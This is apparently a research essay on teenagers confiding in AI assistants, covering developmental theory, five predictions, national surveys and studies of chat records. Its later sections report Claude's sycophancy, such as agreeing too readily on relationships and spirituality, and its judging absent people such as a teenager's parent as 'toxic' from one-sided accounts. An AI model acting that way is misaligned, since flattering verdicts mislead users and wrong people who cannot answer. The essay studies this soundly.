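Suppose the girl jokes about her confirmation class to a friend who takes the class seriously. The friend might disagree and say the class helped her when her parents separated, and the girl would then have to answer a view she had not considered. The friend might be hurt and sit somewhere else at lunch, and the girl would learn that her words had an effect she did not intend and that she now has to put it right. Or the friend might say the joke was unfair to the volunteer who gives up his Saturdays to run the class, and the girl would learn what somebody whose respect she wants regards as decent.

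Neugnot-Cerioli argues that friction helps teenagers learn to repair relationships as well as revise beliefs, and there is some evidence that these lessons last. *Personality Effects on Romantic Relationship Quality through Friendship Quality* cites research in which people who resolved conflicts well with friends at 16 were less hostile and more committed in romantic relationships as young adults. Such associations are weak to moderate, and an even-tempered person might do well at both ages without having learned anything from friends.

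An assistant can disagree with the girl, and may argue its case better than a 15-year-old friend would. It can give part of a moral reaction by telling her that the joke was unkind, but she won't have to face the assistant at school on Monday. It can explain that her friend may be upset, but the assistant is not the one she hurt, and she owes it no apology. She also gets no practice at listening to someone else's problems, as she often would with a friend. When Malamut and Andrews could check both sides, 63 per cent of the pupils named as someone to discuss problems with had named the other pupil in return.

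### How an assistant could help

These losses occur only if the teenager would otherwise have talked to a friend or parent, and often they would not have. Teenagers decide whether to confide partly by guessing how the other person will react, and Kullberg and colleagues report that they dislike it when parents respond with sadness or worry. The girl may be silent at home because she expects her grandmother to be upset. With an assistant, she can try out what she wants to say and ask it to answer as a worried grandmother might. She may find that what she most needs to say is that she still wants to come to church at Christmas. After that, she may be readier to have the real conversation. Young people already use assistants in this way. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people aged 14 to 22, some of whom had asked for advice on a difficult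 conversation at work or on how to word an email to a grieving friend.

Rehearsal also suits Erikson's idea of a moratorium, a period for trying out beliefs without committing to them, because a belief tried out on one's family can be hard to take back. If the girl announces at dinner that she no longer believes in God, her parents may treat her as an unbeliever for years, and she may feel bound to defend a position she held for a week. If she tells an assistant instead, she can change her mind a few days later without anyone holding her to what she said.

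The comparison is different again for isolated teenagers. Kullberg and colleagues cite estimates that 80 to 95 per cent of adolescents have someone they can turn to, which leaves 5 to 20 per cent with nobody. Hopelab interviewed one young adult who was estranged from their family and used a chatbot for the sort of advice others get from a parent. An assistant might even increase human contact if it helps a lonely boy work out how to join the group he sits near at lunch. Neugnot-Cerioli thinks structured support of this kind could benefit adolescents more than most people, because they are so sensitive to feedback.

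Some questions are unsafe to ask at home. A gay teenager may have good reason to believe that his parents would throw him out, and a girl may need to know whether what an uncle does to her is normal. Advising these teenagers to talk to their parents could do harm, and friends might repeat what they hear. A teenager can ask an assistant first, and it can help them find a safe adult. Assistants can also help with less dramatic questions. A teenage girl told Hopelab that she asked a chatbot about her body because she didn't feel judged. Confiding in an assistant is not completely safe, however. Another interviewee believed that deleting a log was enough to keep a conversation private, but Hopelab points out that companies can suffer data breaches and have their own reasons to use what people tell them.

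Friends may benefit as well. One young adult turned to a chatbot after a friend who had just been through a break-up could no longer bear to hear about other people's relationships. That was considerate, but someone who always spares their friends may deprive them of the chance to help. Hopelab's researchers wonder what it does to young people when their friends no longer need them.

### Five predictions

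The theories can be wrong about assistants, so it helps to set out what they predict and what result would count against each prediction.

1. Teenagers with weaker relationships will confide in assistants more. This follows from Sullivan's idea that young people look for whoever can meet a need, and from the evidence that children tell warm parents more. It would be wrong if teenagers with warm parents and close friends confided in assistants just as much, perhaps because people who open up easily do so with everyone. A correlation alone would not settle the matter, since confiding in an assistant might also weaken relationships.

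2. Disclosure to an assistant will lower disclosure to parents. Stattin and Kerr's work implies that parents depend on what their children choose to tell them, and a teenager who already feels understood has less reason to choose them. Because disclosure to parents falls with age anyway, it would have to fall faster among teenagers who start confiding in an assistant than among similar teenagers who don't. If it fell at the same rate, or rose because they had rehearsed, the prediction would fail. Researchers should also measure private feelings separately from whereabouts, because a girl could go on telling her mother where she is while telling her nothing else.

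3. An agreeable confidant will narrow exploration. This is exploration in Marcia's sense, and Neugnot-Cerioli's point about friction suggests that people do less of it when nothing contradicts them. The opposite result is quite possible. Self-determination theory holds that people internalise values more readily when others acknowledge their feelings, and a teenager who feels accepted may be braver about questioning herself. A fair test would therefore separate sympathy for her feelings from agreement with her conclusions. If teenagers whose assistant endorsed their conclusions went on to consider as many alternatives as those whose assistant did not, the prediction would be wrong.

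4. A confidant who asks questions will widen exploration. Grusec and Goodnow thought that children accept a value more readily when it seems to come from within, and questions leave the teenager to find her own reasons. But questions can lead. "Have you thought about why your parents need you to believe this?" sounds open and isn't. The prediction would fail if questioned teenagers only defended their first view harder, or if they all arrived at the view that the questions implied. One useful measure would be whether a teenager can describe her parents' position accurately, since Knafo and Schwartz found that adolescents who had explored did this better.

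5. An assistant's influence will be greatest in early adolescence, and on matters where the teenager has heard no human view. The first half comes from the experiments in which younger participants moved further towards other people's answers. If 17-year-olds shifted as much as 12-year-olds after the same conversation, it would be wrong. The second half rests on reasoning more than on evidence. A teenager who has heard her grandmother, her priest and her best friend on prayer can weigh an assistant's answer against theirs, but she may have nothing to set against its answer on a subject that nobody around her mentions. Equal shifts on familiar and unfamiliar subjects would count against this. If it is right, the teenagers with questions they can't ask at home, who may have most to gain from an assistant, are also the most open to its influence. Age complicates the prediction too, because how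 easily a conversation sways someone is different from how many such conversations they have. A 12-year-old may be easier to sway, but a 17-year-old usually has more that she would rather not discuss with her parents, and could end up more influenced overall.

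## Surveys of how many teenagers confide in assistants

How much the five predictions matter in practice depends on how many teenagers confide in assistants, and how often. Since early 2025, several groups of researchers have surveyed national samples of young Americans about this. Their main estimates range from 12 to 37 per cent, and differences in what each group asked, and whom, help explain the range. All the groups measured use but did not ask what the teenagers value, so the figures help show how many teenagers an assistant could influence, not whether it has influenced them.

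### What the researchers asked

The lowest figure comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a parent of each, between 25 September and 9 October 2025. They asked teenagers who used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai whether they had ever used them for each of eight purposes, including to "Get emotional support or advice". Eighteen per cent of these users said yes to that item, which is 12 per cent of all the teenagers surveyed. More of the full sample had used chatbots for help with schoolwork (54 per cent) or casual conversation (16 per cent).

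A team led from RAND, a research institute, has run two national surveys of people aged 12 to 21. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, questioned 1,058 of them in February and March 2025. They found that 13.1 per cent had gone to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, put a similar question to 1,009 people in November 2025, and the share was 19.2 per cent. (The later paper dates the earlier survey to 2024, but the earlier paper gives the months.)

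Young adults raise both averages. The published figures by age group imply that about 8 per cent of those aged 12 to 17 had asked for such advice in early 2025, and about 16 per cent in November. Some of that doubling may come from the wording, because in November the researchers added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and Character.AI and Meta AI to the list of examples. Across everyone aged 12 to 21, the growth was all in occasional use. Among those who had asked for such advice, the share who did so at least monthly fell from 65.5 per cent in early 2025 to 42.8 per cent in November. As a share of the whole age group, these regular users went from about 8.6 per cent to 8.2 per cent.

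Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for young people, surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for its report *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who used AI, 37 per cent had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", and 13 per cent did so weekly or more often.

A year earlier, the same organisation had asked about AI companions. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports that nearly three in four teenagers had used one, and that a third of those users, or roughly a quarter of all teenagers, had chosen a companion over a person for a serious conversation. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey covered 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, and defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios says this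 could include ChatGPT and Claude, but Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) describes the survey as being about companions rather than assistants. The teenagers surveyed probably also differed on whether the definition included assistants.

Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports a still higher figure. In a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, 49.2 per cent of chatbot users gave emotional or mental health support as a reason for using one. The university's figures for daily use are inconsistent. It reports that 11.4 per cent use chatbots "every day or nearly every day", but elsewhere that about 1 in 20 use them daily. The two figures may correspond to different answers on the same scale.

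| Survey | When | Ages | What counted | Share of users | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 18% | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | Early 2025 | 12–21 | Advice or help when sad, angry or nervous | – | 13.1% |
| McBain and colleagues | November 2025 | 12–21 | The same, or when stressed | – | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media, companions | Spring 2025 | 13–17 | Chose AI over a person for a serious conversation | about 33% | about 24% |
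| Common Sense Media, all AI | March 2026 | 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% | about 32% |
| Florida Atlantic University | – | 13–17 | Emotional or mental health support | 49% | about 30% |

### Why the figures run from 12 to 37 per cent

Pew's 12 per cent is a share of all teenagers, while Common Sense Media's 37 per cent leaves out those who never use AI. Among AI users, Pew's figure rises to 18 per cent, which narrows the gap between the two surveys by about a quarter.

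The difference in ages should make the gap between the two surveys smaller, because Common Sense Media included children aged 9 to 12, who confide least. Without them, its figure for AI users would be about 43 per cent, even further above Pew's figure for teenagers.

Pew's 18 per cent and Common Sense Media's 37 per cent both cover anyone who has ever confided, but Pew asked for a yes or no, while Common Sense Media offered a scale from "never" to "almost constantly". Children who chose "less than once a month" account for 14 of the 37 percentage points. Without them, the figure is 23 per cent, which is not far from Pew's. A boy who once told ChatGPT about a bad week might choose "less than once a month" on the scale but answer no to Pew, because he doesn't think of himself as someone who confides in a chatbot.

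The two organisations also defined AI differently. Pew asked about chatbots, while Common Sense Media also included AI summaries above search results, image generators and writing aids such as Grammarly, and so counted 86 per cent of its sample as users, against Pew's 64 per cent. Many of those extra users have only read a search summary, which should lower the share of users who confide. But teenagers who typed a worry into Google and read the summary may have counted that as discussing it with AI, which would raise the share.

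The wording of a survey question can also affect the results. A teenager who asks an assistant how to answer a friend who has stopped replying is discussing a personal problem, but might not call the reply emotional support. In the companion survey, for example, only 12 per cent said they used companions for emotional or mental health support, though a third of users had taken a serious matter to one instead of to a person, according to the California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*.

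Wording and the answer scale probably explain most of the remaining difference, and five months of growth may explain some. Nobody has asked the same teenagers both questions, so the effect of each factor is unknown. The Florida Atlantic figure is harder to explain because "emotional or mental health support" sounds as narrow as Pew's phrase, yet the share of users is more than twice as high.

The lowest estimate, Pew's 12 per cent, amounts to about 2.5 million Americans aged 13 to 17, or between 1.8 and 3.3 million given Pew's margin of error of 3.3 points. This assumes a population of about 21 million in that age range, based on the weights in the November survey by McBain and colleagues, which imply about 25.5 million Americans aged 12 to 17, or 4.25 million for each year of age. The estimate covers teenagers who have ever gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, even once. It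 also includes those who used a companion app, because Pew's question named Character.ai alongside ChatGPT.

### Which teenagers confide, and why

Most teenagers who try companions do so for fun or out of curiosity. The more personal reasons that Education Week (2025) reports from the companion survey were that companions give advice (18 per cent), are always available to listen (17 per cent) and don't judge (14 per cent). Twelve per cent said they could tell a companion things they would not tell a friend or relative. The girl who doubted her prayers would belong in that last group. These answers resemble the reasons Kullberg and colleagues gave for teenagers sometimes preferring a neutral adult to a close friend.

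Confiding becomes more common with age. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 29 per cent of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 39 per cent of those aged 13 to 15 and 48 per cent of those aged 16 and 17. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025), which surveyed 303 pupils at five Flemish schools in 2023, found that younger pupils were more likely to have used My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot. This does not show that younger pupils confide more, because the study measured only whether they had ever sent My AI a message, which a 12-year-old may do out of curiosity.

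Younger teenagers seem more trusting. CSBA reports that in the companion survey, 27 per cent of those aged 13 and 14 trusted a companion's advice, compared with 20 per cent of those aged 15 to 17. This fits the suggestion that a 12-year-old is easier to sway while a 17-year-old has more to confide, though teenagers can say they trust advice without being influenced by it.

Sex differences vary across the surveys. McBain and colleagues found that the odds of asking a chatbot for mental health advice were about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men. In the Florida Atlantic study, boys were more likely to report every motive, including emotional support. Pew and Common Sense Media found little or no difference. One possible reason is that McBain and colleagues asked about times when respondents felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which girls may report more often.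 Questions about chatbot use in general may instead reflect boys' greater enthusiasm for the technology.

McClain and colleagues also found that 21 per cent of Black teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13 per cent of Hispanic and 8 per cent of White teenagers. McBain and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and White respondents in whether they had ever done so. Among those who had, Black respondents were much more likely to do so monthly, but that result is based on 16 Black users.

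### Loneliness

The 2026 Common Sense Media survey gives some support to the first prediction, that teenagers with weaker relationships would confide in assistants more. Among AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time, 45 per cent had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, against 31 per cent of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The gap was similar between children who found it hard to make friends (48 per cent) and those who didn't find it hard at all (31 per cent). Loneliness cannot be the whole explanation, though, since nearly a third of the children who had no trouble making friends had also confided in AI.

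These figures do not show whether loneliness leads teenagers to confide in chatbots, confiding makes them lonelier, or something else causes both. One boy might start telling ChatGPT about his day because he has moved to a new school and is lonely. Another might find ChatGPT less effort than his friends, stop answering their messages and become lonely. A third might become depressed, which makes him both avoid people and lie awake wanting to talk. All three would give the same answers in a single survey. Common Sense Media acknowledges this limitation. It also affects a Danish study that Vanhoffelen and colleagues cite, in which pupils who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than pupils who didn't use chatbots. Only repeated surveys or randomised trials could distinguish between these explanations.

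### Brazil, France and the United States

For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) at the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 1,000 people aged 13 to 17 in each of these countries in November and December 2025. They recruited only teenagers who had already used a chatbot, through commercial online panels whose members had agreed to take surveys. In Brazil, more than half the sample went to private schools and 58 per cent lived in a major capital. The percentages therefore describe chatbot users who are comfortable online, and don't show how many teenagers in each country confide in assistants.

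The differences between countries are still large. About 30 per cent of the American users and 34 per cent of the Brazilians often used chatbots to express thoughts and feelings, but fewer than 15 per cent of the French did. The French had started using chatbots later than the Americans, and Bickham and colleagues suggest that teenagers may begin with facts and schoolwork and move on to personal matters as they gain experience. Brazil does not fit this idea well, because the Brazilians had also started later than the Americans and confided at least as much. Seeing a chatbot as nonjudgmental does not seem to be enough to make teenagers confide in it either, since about three quarters or more of the American and French users described a chatbot they often used that way, against 47 per cent of the Brazilians.

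Most of the teenagers who asked a chatbot for personal advice also asked a person. More than 70 per cent in the United States and Brazil had asked a parent about the same subject, as had 55 per cent in France, and majorities in all three countries had asked a friend. These teenagers seem to be adding a confidant rather than replacing one. But the second prediction was about change, and a single survey cannot show whether they tell their parents less than they used to, or whether they asked the chatbot first and had already made up their minds when they spoke to their parents.

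Daily users were more likely than less frequent users to say they felt the need to consult a chatbot before making decisions. The figures were 49 and 18 per cent in the United States, 53 and 30 per cent in Brazil, and 33 and 18 per cent in France. American daily users were also more likely to share personal thoughts and feelings often (49 against 18 per cent) and to feel more comfortable asking a chatbot for help than asking another person (60 against 27 per cent).

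The survey result about decisions is the most relevant to the worry that teenagers will learn to keep asking assistants what to do. It doesn't show that daily use creates a need for help with decisions, because people who dislike deciding alone have more reason to use a chatbot every day. It also doesn't distinguish between decisions as different as which topic to revise first and whether to report a friend for stealing.

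### What parents know and think

In the November 2025 survey by McBain and colleagues, 63.3 per cent of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody that they did so. Twenty-eight per cent had told a friend, and 16.4 per cent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. These figures come from fewer than 200 users, many of them aged 18 to 21, though McBain and colleagues found no significant difference by age.

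The 63 per cent had told no one about using the chatbot, but they may have told someone about the problem itself. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to mend a quarrel, then talks the quarrel over with her mother without mentioning ChatGPT, is among them. Her mother can't ask what ChatGPT advised because she doesn't know her daughter used it. The figure is therefore compatible with Bickham and colleagues' finding that most had also asked a parent.

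Many parents would object if they knew. McClain and colleagues asked parents which uses of chatbots they would accept for their own teenager. Fifty-eight per cent would not be comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, 18 per cent would, and 20 per cent were unsure. It was the only listed use that most parents rejected. Parents in households earning under $30,000 a year were more likely to accept it (30 per cent) than those in households earning $75,000 or more (18 per cent), perhaps because poorer families find it harder to pay for a counsellor. Parents also underestimated chatbot use of any kind, as 51 per cent said their teenager used chatbots, while 64 per cent of teenagers said they did. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall found that teenagers hold things back partly to avoid being controlled, so parents may hear little about teenagers confiding in chatbots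 partly because they disapprove of it.

### How many have an assistant as their primary confidant

Only Common Sense Media, in its 2026 survey, came close to asking whether young people usually turn to an assistant first. It asked children whom they would choose to talk to first about their feelings or personal problems. Fifty-six per cent chose a trusted adult, 32 per cent a friend, 5 per cent an AI chatbot and 5 per cent no one. Among children who often felt lonely, 14 per cent chose a chatbot, as did 16 per cent of those who rated their happiness at 6 or below out of 10.

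If the 5 per cent figure held for Americans aged 13 to 17, it would mean about a million teenagers. But it represents only about 60 children in the sample, some as young as 9, and they were predicting what they would do rather than reporting what they had done. The figure could be too low, since a boy who sincerely says he would go to his father first may turn to ChatGPT at midnight when his father is asleep. It could also be too high, if some children named a chatbot because the rest of the questionnaire was about AI.

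How often teenagers confide in an assistant is a poor measure of whether it is their primary confidant. In the November survey by McBain and colleagues, about 3 per cent of all those aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice at least weekly. In Common Sense Media's survey, about 11 per cent of all children discussed feelings or personal problems with AI that often. Some of them surely also talk to a best friend every day, and for them the assistant is not the primary confidant. A reserved boy who confides twice a year, and only in ChatGPT, has an assistant as his primary confidant, but a question about frequency would class him as an occasional user.

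A reasonable guess is therefore that about one in twenty teenagers in the United States confided primarily in an assistant in early 2026, but no survey measures this well. A better question would ask teenagers to recall the last time something private troubled them, and to say whom or what they told first and whom they told afterwards. Asking the same teenagers every year could also show whether the assistant had replaced a parent or friend as a confidant.

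## Records of real conversations

Records of real conversations don't depend on a teenager's memory or idea of what counts as confiding, but they are hard to get because the conversations are private and chatbot companies hold most of them. One large study has recorded what American children type. The most detailed studies of how assistants reply are of adult users.

### What children type into chatbots

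*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) draws on data from Aura, a company that employs some of the researchers and sells an app parents use to monitor a child's phone or tablet. Families can add an Aura keyboard, which records what the child types. The sample was 3,363 children who typed something into at least one of 88 chatbot apps between January and September 2025. About seven in ten were aged 13 to 17, and most of the rest were younger.

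The researchers counted in "user-app-days", each of which is everything one child types into one app on one day. If a girl asks ChatGPT about algebra and, later that day, about her prayers, that makes one user-app-day with two themes. If she also writes to Character.AI that day, that makes a second user-app-day. The 42,355 user-app-days therefore give more weight to heavy users. Half the children appeared on four days or fewer, while one appeared on 247.

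There was too much text for people to read, so a language model labelled it with 11 themes that the researchers had drawn up from samples. To check the themes, two people independently labelled the same 40 records and agreed on 80 per cent of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then compared the model's labels with human ones on 360 records. The model scored 0.81, where 1 would mean that it missed no theme and added none. That is good enough for a broad picture, but the counts for rare themes are less certain, because a few false labels can noticeably inflate a small count.

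| Theme | Share of user-app-days | Share of children | Average days per child who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as a tool, including schoolwork and general questions | 62% | 83% | 9.4 |
| Violence | 15% | 21% | 9.2 |
| Sexual role-play | 15% | 16% | 11.8 |
| General role-play | 9% | 18% | 6.0 |
| Romantic role-play | 8% | 15% | 7.1 |
| Friend-like conversation | 6% | 25% | 3.1 |
| Support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness | 3% | 12% | 3.1 |
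| Help with real social situations | 3% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Support with anger or frustration | 1% | 8% | 2.3 |

Together, the two kinds of emotional support took up between 3 and 4.5 per cent of user-app-days, depending on how often they coincided. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the children had sought such support at least once, close to the 18 per cent of teenage chatbot users who told Pew they had. The last column, which divides the days by the children, suggests that most of them did so only occasionally. Children who sought support with sadness or anxiety did so on about three recorded days in nine months, on average, while those who engaged in sexual role-play did so on nearly twelve. A few children may have confided every night, but these averages don't suggest that many had a chatbot as their regular confidant.

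The true share of confiding is probably higher than the share counted under the two support themes. Maheux and colleagues invented examples of each theme to protect the children's privacy. In these examples, "Can I tell you what happened at school?" counts as friend-like conversation, and a request for help in telling one's parents about a bad grade counts as help with a social situation, though both are confiding in the ordinary sense. There was no theme for moral or religious questions. If the girl who doubted her prayers had simply asked whether it is wrong to doubt what her family believes, the model might have labelled her question as use of a tool, the same label as for her algebra.

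Children typed the most words on days when their conversations included violence, followed by days with sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. This may mean that they become more absorbed in such conversations than in homework, although the counts include everything a child typed into the app that day, and children who sought support often also used the same app as a tool that day. More than 250 of the 417 children who sought help with sadness, anxiety or loneliness did so in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant.

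Older teenagers used chatbots more as tools, in 80 per cent of user-app-days at 16 and 17 compared with about half among children under 12. Violence appeared in 15 to 24 per cent of the younger children's user-app-days, compared with 6 to 8 per cent at 16 and 17, and sexual and romantic role-play were also more common among the younger children. The comparison may exaggerate the effect of age. Parents may install monitoring software for a 10-year-old because he already takes risks, and a 17-year-old is better at avoiding it. Some recorded ages are also wrong, since eight users were recorded as one year old. According to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat with its characters from 25 November 2025, so role-play may since have become less common.

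Every family in the study had installed monitoring software, and this could bias the results in either direction. Worried parents may be more likely to buy it, which would make troubled children more common in the sample. But children could avoid the monitoring by switching off the keyboard, opening the chatbot in a browser, speaking instead of typing or borrowing a friend's phone. Maheux and colleagues expect they missed some of the most explicit conversations for this reason, and they may well have missed some of the most private ones too. For example, a gay teenager who fears his parents' reaction is unlikely to write about being gay on a keyboard they installed.

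The keyboard also recorded only what the child typed. If a boy typed something violent, the researchers could not tell whether he had introduced the violence or was answering a character that had threatened him. They also could not tell whether a chatbot sympathized with a child who wrote that her parents were unfair, asked her a question or judged her parents.

### What OpenAI, Google and Character.AI have published

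The companies have records of what both the user and the assistant wrote, but none of these three appears to have published a comparable analysis of teenagers. OpenAI has published the most about adults. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that self-expression made up a fairly small share of messages. United Nations University puts the share for relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 per cent, and calls the idea that AI is becoming people's therapist a myth. But users send more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and 1.9 per cent of that is about 48 million. Gizmodo points out that the study left out users under 18. OpenAI now updates such figures regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, but OpenAI says that it also samples only accounts with a declared age of at least 18.

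OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that in a single week, nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. The same teenagers may also confide in it, so the figure doesn't show how common confiding is. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has said that OpenAI is trying to study "emotional overreliance", which he called "a really common thing" among young people, according to Fortune (2026). When it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, OpenAI promised to publish what it learns. It has begun with tests of how its models handle subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, which are useful but don't show what teenagers ask.

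Google has compared two weeks of conversations in Gemini and AI Mode with how Americans spend their days. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Data Compares Gemini & AI Mode Use Against Daily Life*, paperwork, health, money and shopping take up a much larger share of the conversations than of people's time. The comparison covers Americans in general, not teenagers specifically. For Character.AI, outside researchers have had to ask users for their logs. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) obtained 253 conversations from 11 volunteers aged 13 to 21, a sample that cannot show how common any kind of conversation is. It showed eight extracts to parents and psychologists to find out what worried them.

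Adults have donated larger sets of chat histories. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed the histories of 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who had also answered a questionnaire about depression. Those with at least moderate symptoms devoted a larger share of their conversations to mental health (5.7 against 3.1 per cent) and to loneliness or isolation (2.2 against 0.8 per cent), and more of their use fell between 11 at night and 5 in the morning. ChatGPT pointed the two groups towards professional help about equally often, in 16.9 and 16.0 per cent of the relevant exchanges. The histories don't show whether these people confided in ChatGPT instead of a friend or as well as one.

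### How often Claude agrees too readily

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looks more closely at how its assistant responds when people ask what to do. Researchers took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier then picked out about 38,000, or 6 per cent, in which someone wanted to know what they personally should do. "Should I tell my grandmother?" would count, but a general question about why people lose their faith would not. More than half of these conversations were about health or careers, and 12 per cent were about relationships.

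Another Claude model graded the replies for sycophancy. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its view when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. The grader marked 9 per cent of all the conversations as sycophantic, but 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Anthropic had people check only a small subset of the grades, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the large differences between topics.

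The result on spirituality bears most directly on the girl's question, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Claude is plainly being sycophantic if it praises the courage of a man who writes that God has told him to give away his savings. But if a believer asks how to pray about a hard decision, answering within her faith is arguably respectful, though a grader that looks for willingness to disagree might mark it down. Sycophancy also has no fixed direction, so an assistant that agrees too readily could confirm the girl's doubts one day and her faith a few days later, after a moving service.

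Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of the conversations in which the user pushed back against its view, and in 9 per cent of the others. Users pushed back in 21 per cent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 per cent. This can explain only a small part of the higher rate of sycophancy on relationships. If pushing back were the only thing that mattered, that rate would be about 11 per cent, but it was 25. Something else must matter more, and a likely candidate is that Claude hears only one side of a quarrel.

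Anthropic then tried to train Claude to stop being sycophantic. Its researchers invented relationship scenarios in which the user criticises Claude's first answer or gives a lot of one-sided detail, and had a copy of Claude grade the replies against its written principles. They tested the new model by having it continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the previous replies were its own. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. Because the researchers had chosen difficult conversations, the rate in ordinary use may not have halved. The two models also differed in other ways, so the researchers could not say how much of the improvement came from this training.

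### When the absent party is a parent

In the relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, with only the user's account to go on. That person is often a partner when the user is an adult, but will often be a parent when the user is a teenager. Suppose a 14-year-old boy writes that his mother has taken his phone for a month and reads his messages, and asks whether she is being controlling. He doesn't mention that she found a stranger asking him for photographs, perhaps because he is embarrassed or because she never told him this was the reason. If the assistant says she is, it has judged her without knowing the most important fact.

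Grusec and Goodnow thought that a child is more likely to accept a parent's value if he thinks the parent has acted appropriately, which is what the boy has asked the assistant to judge. If the assistant's verdict leads him to see the punishment as an attempt to control him, he may also reject his mother's caution about strangers. Even an honest account may mislead the assistant, because teenagers often misperceive what their parents want. The assistant would then reason from the boy's misunderstanding and give it what looks like outside support.

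Human confidants also hear only one side, but they often know the other person. The boy's aunt has known his mother for forty years and might say that this doesn't sound like her, or call her to ask what happened. His mother can't correct the assistant's impression of her if she doesn't know about the conversation, and most young people who asked a chatbot for mental health advice told McBain and colleagues that they had told nobody. An adult who accepts a harsh judgment of a partner can leave, perhaps unwisely, but the boy is 14 and, if he accepts such a judgment of his mother, will still have to live with her and depend on her for years.

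This doesn't mean an assistant should take the parent's side. The boy's account may be accurate, and children whose parents hurt them sometimes leave out the worst of it from loyalty or shame. An assistant that always supplied an innocent explanation for the parent's behavior would be dangerous to these children. The assistant can instead ask for facts that might reveal either the stranger or that his mother hits him, such as what she said when she took the phone and whether he feels safe at home.

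### Handing over moral judgments

The boy's question is also an example of what Sharma and colleagues set out to measure in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They use "value judgment distortion" to mean that a person's judgments about what is right or worthwhile stop being true to that person's own values, as can happen when the assistant's values override them. A Claude model rated each conversation's potential for this on four levels. At "none", the assistant helps the user clarify their values and offers several points of view. At "mild", the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion but still decides for themselves. At "moderate", the user regularly treats the assistant as the judge of right and wrong, and might ask it whether they are a good person. At "severe", the user systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant, and might write that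 they trust nobody else's ethical guidance.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 2,100 conversations were rated severe, about 1 in 210 moderate and about 1 in 70 mild. These rates cover every subject, and about 40 per cent of the conversations involved software development, where moral questions seldom come up. Sharma and colleagues also rated the potential for false beliefs and for actions that don't fit a person's values. At least one of the three reached the moderate level in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1 per cent of those on software. The model's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. But the scale has only four levels, and the model could confuse moderate with severe and still be within one level, so 1 in 2,100 is only a rough estimate.

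In the moderate and severe conversations, Claude most often judged someone's character, using words such as "toxic" or "narcissistic". The person judged was most often someone in the user's life. Nearly all the users had asked for these judgments, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few disputed the answer.

These ratings measure only the potential for distortion, because a single conversation may not show what the user thought before it or did afterwards. Suppose a woman asks whether her brother is selfish for missing their father's birthday, Claude says he is, and she asks whether she should stop speaking to him. She may have thought him selfish for years, in which case Claude didn't change her view. She may also close the app, change her mind and ring him. The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret later in the same conversation,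 and detected none for value judgments in the main sample. This is weak evidence that no distortion occurred, because someone whose values had shifted would probably regard the new judgment as her own and have nothing to regret.

Users seemed to like these conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of approving ratings than average. Approval was below average in the apparent cases of value judgments or actions that users came to regret. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and they were rating the whole conversation rather than the verdict in it. Still, a company that trained an assistant only to earn approval could encourage it to give verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model, of the kind used in training, that was built to favour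 helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest didn't make such verdicts much more or less common.

### What carries over to teenagers

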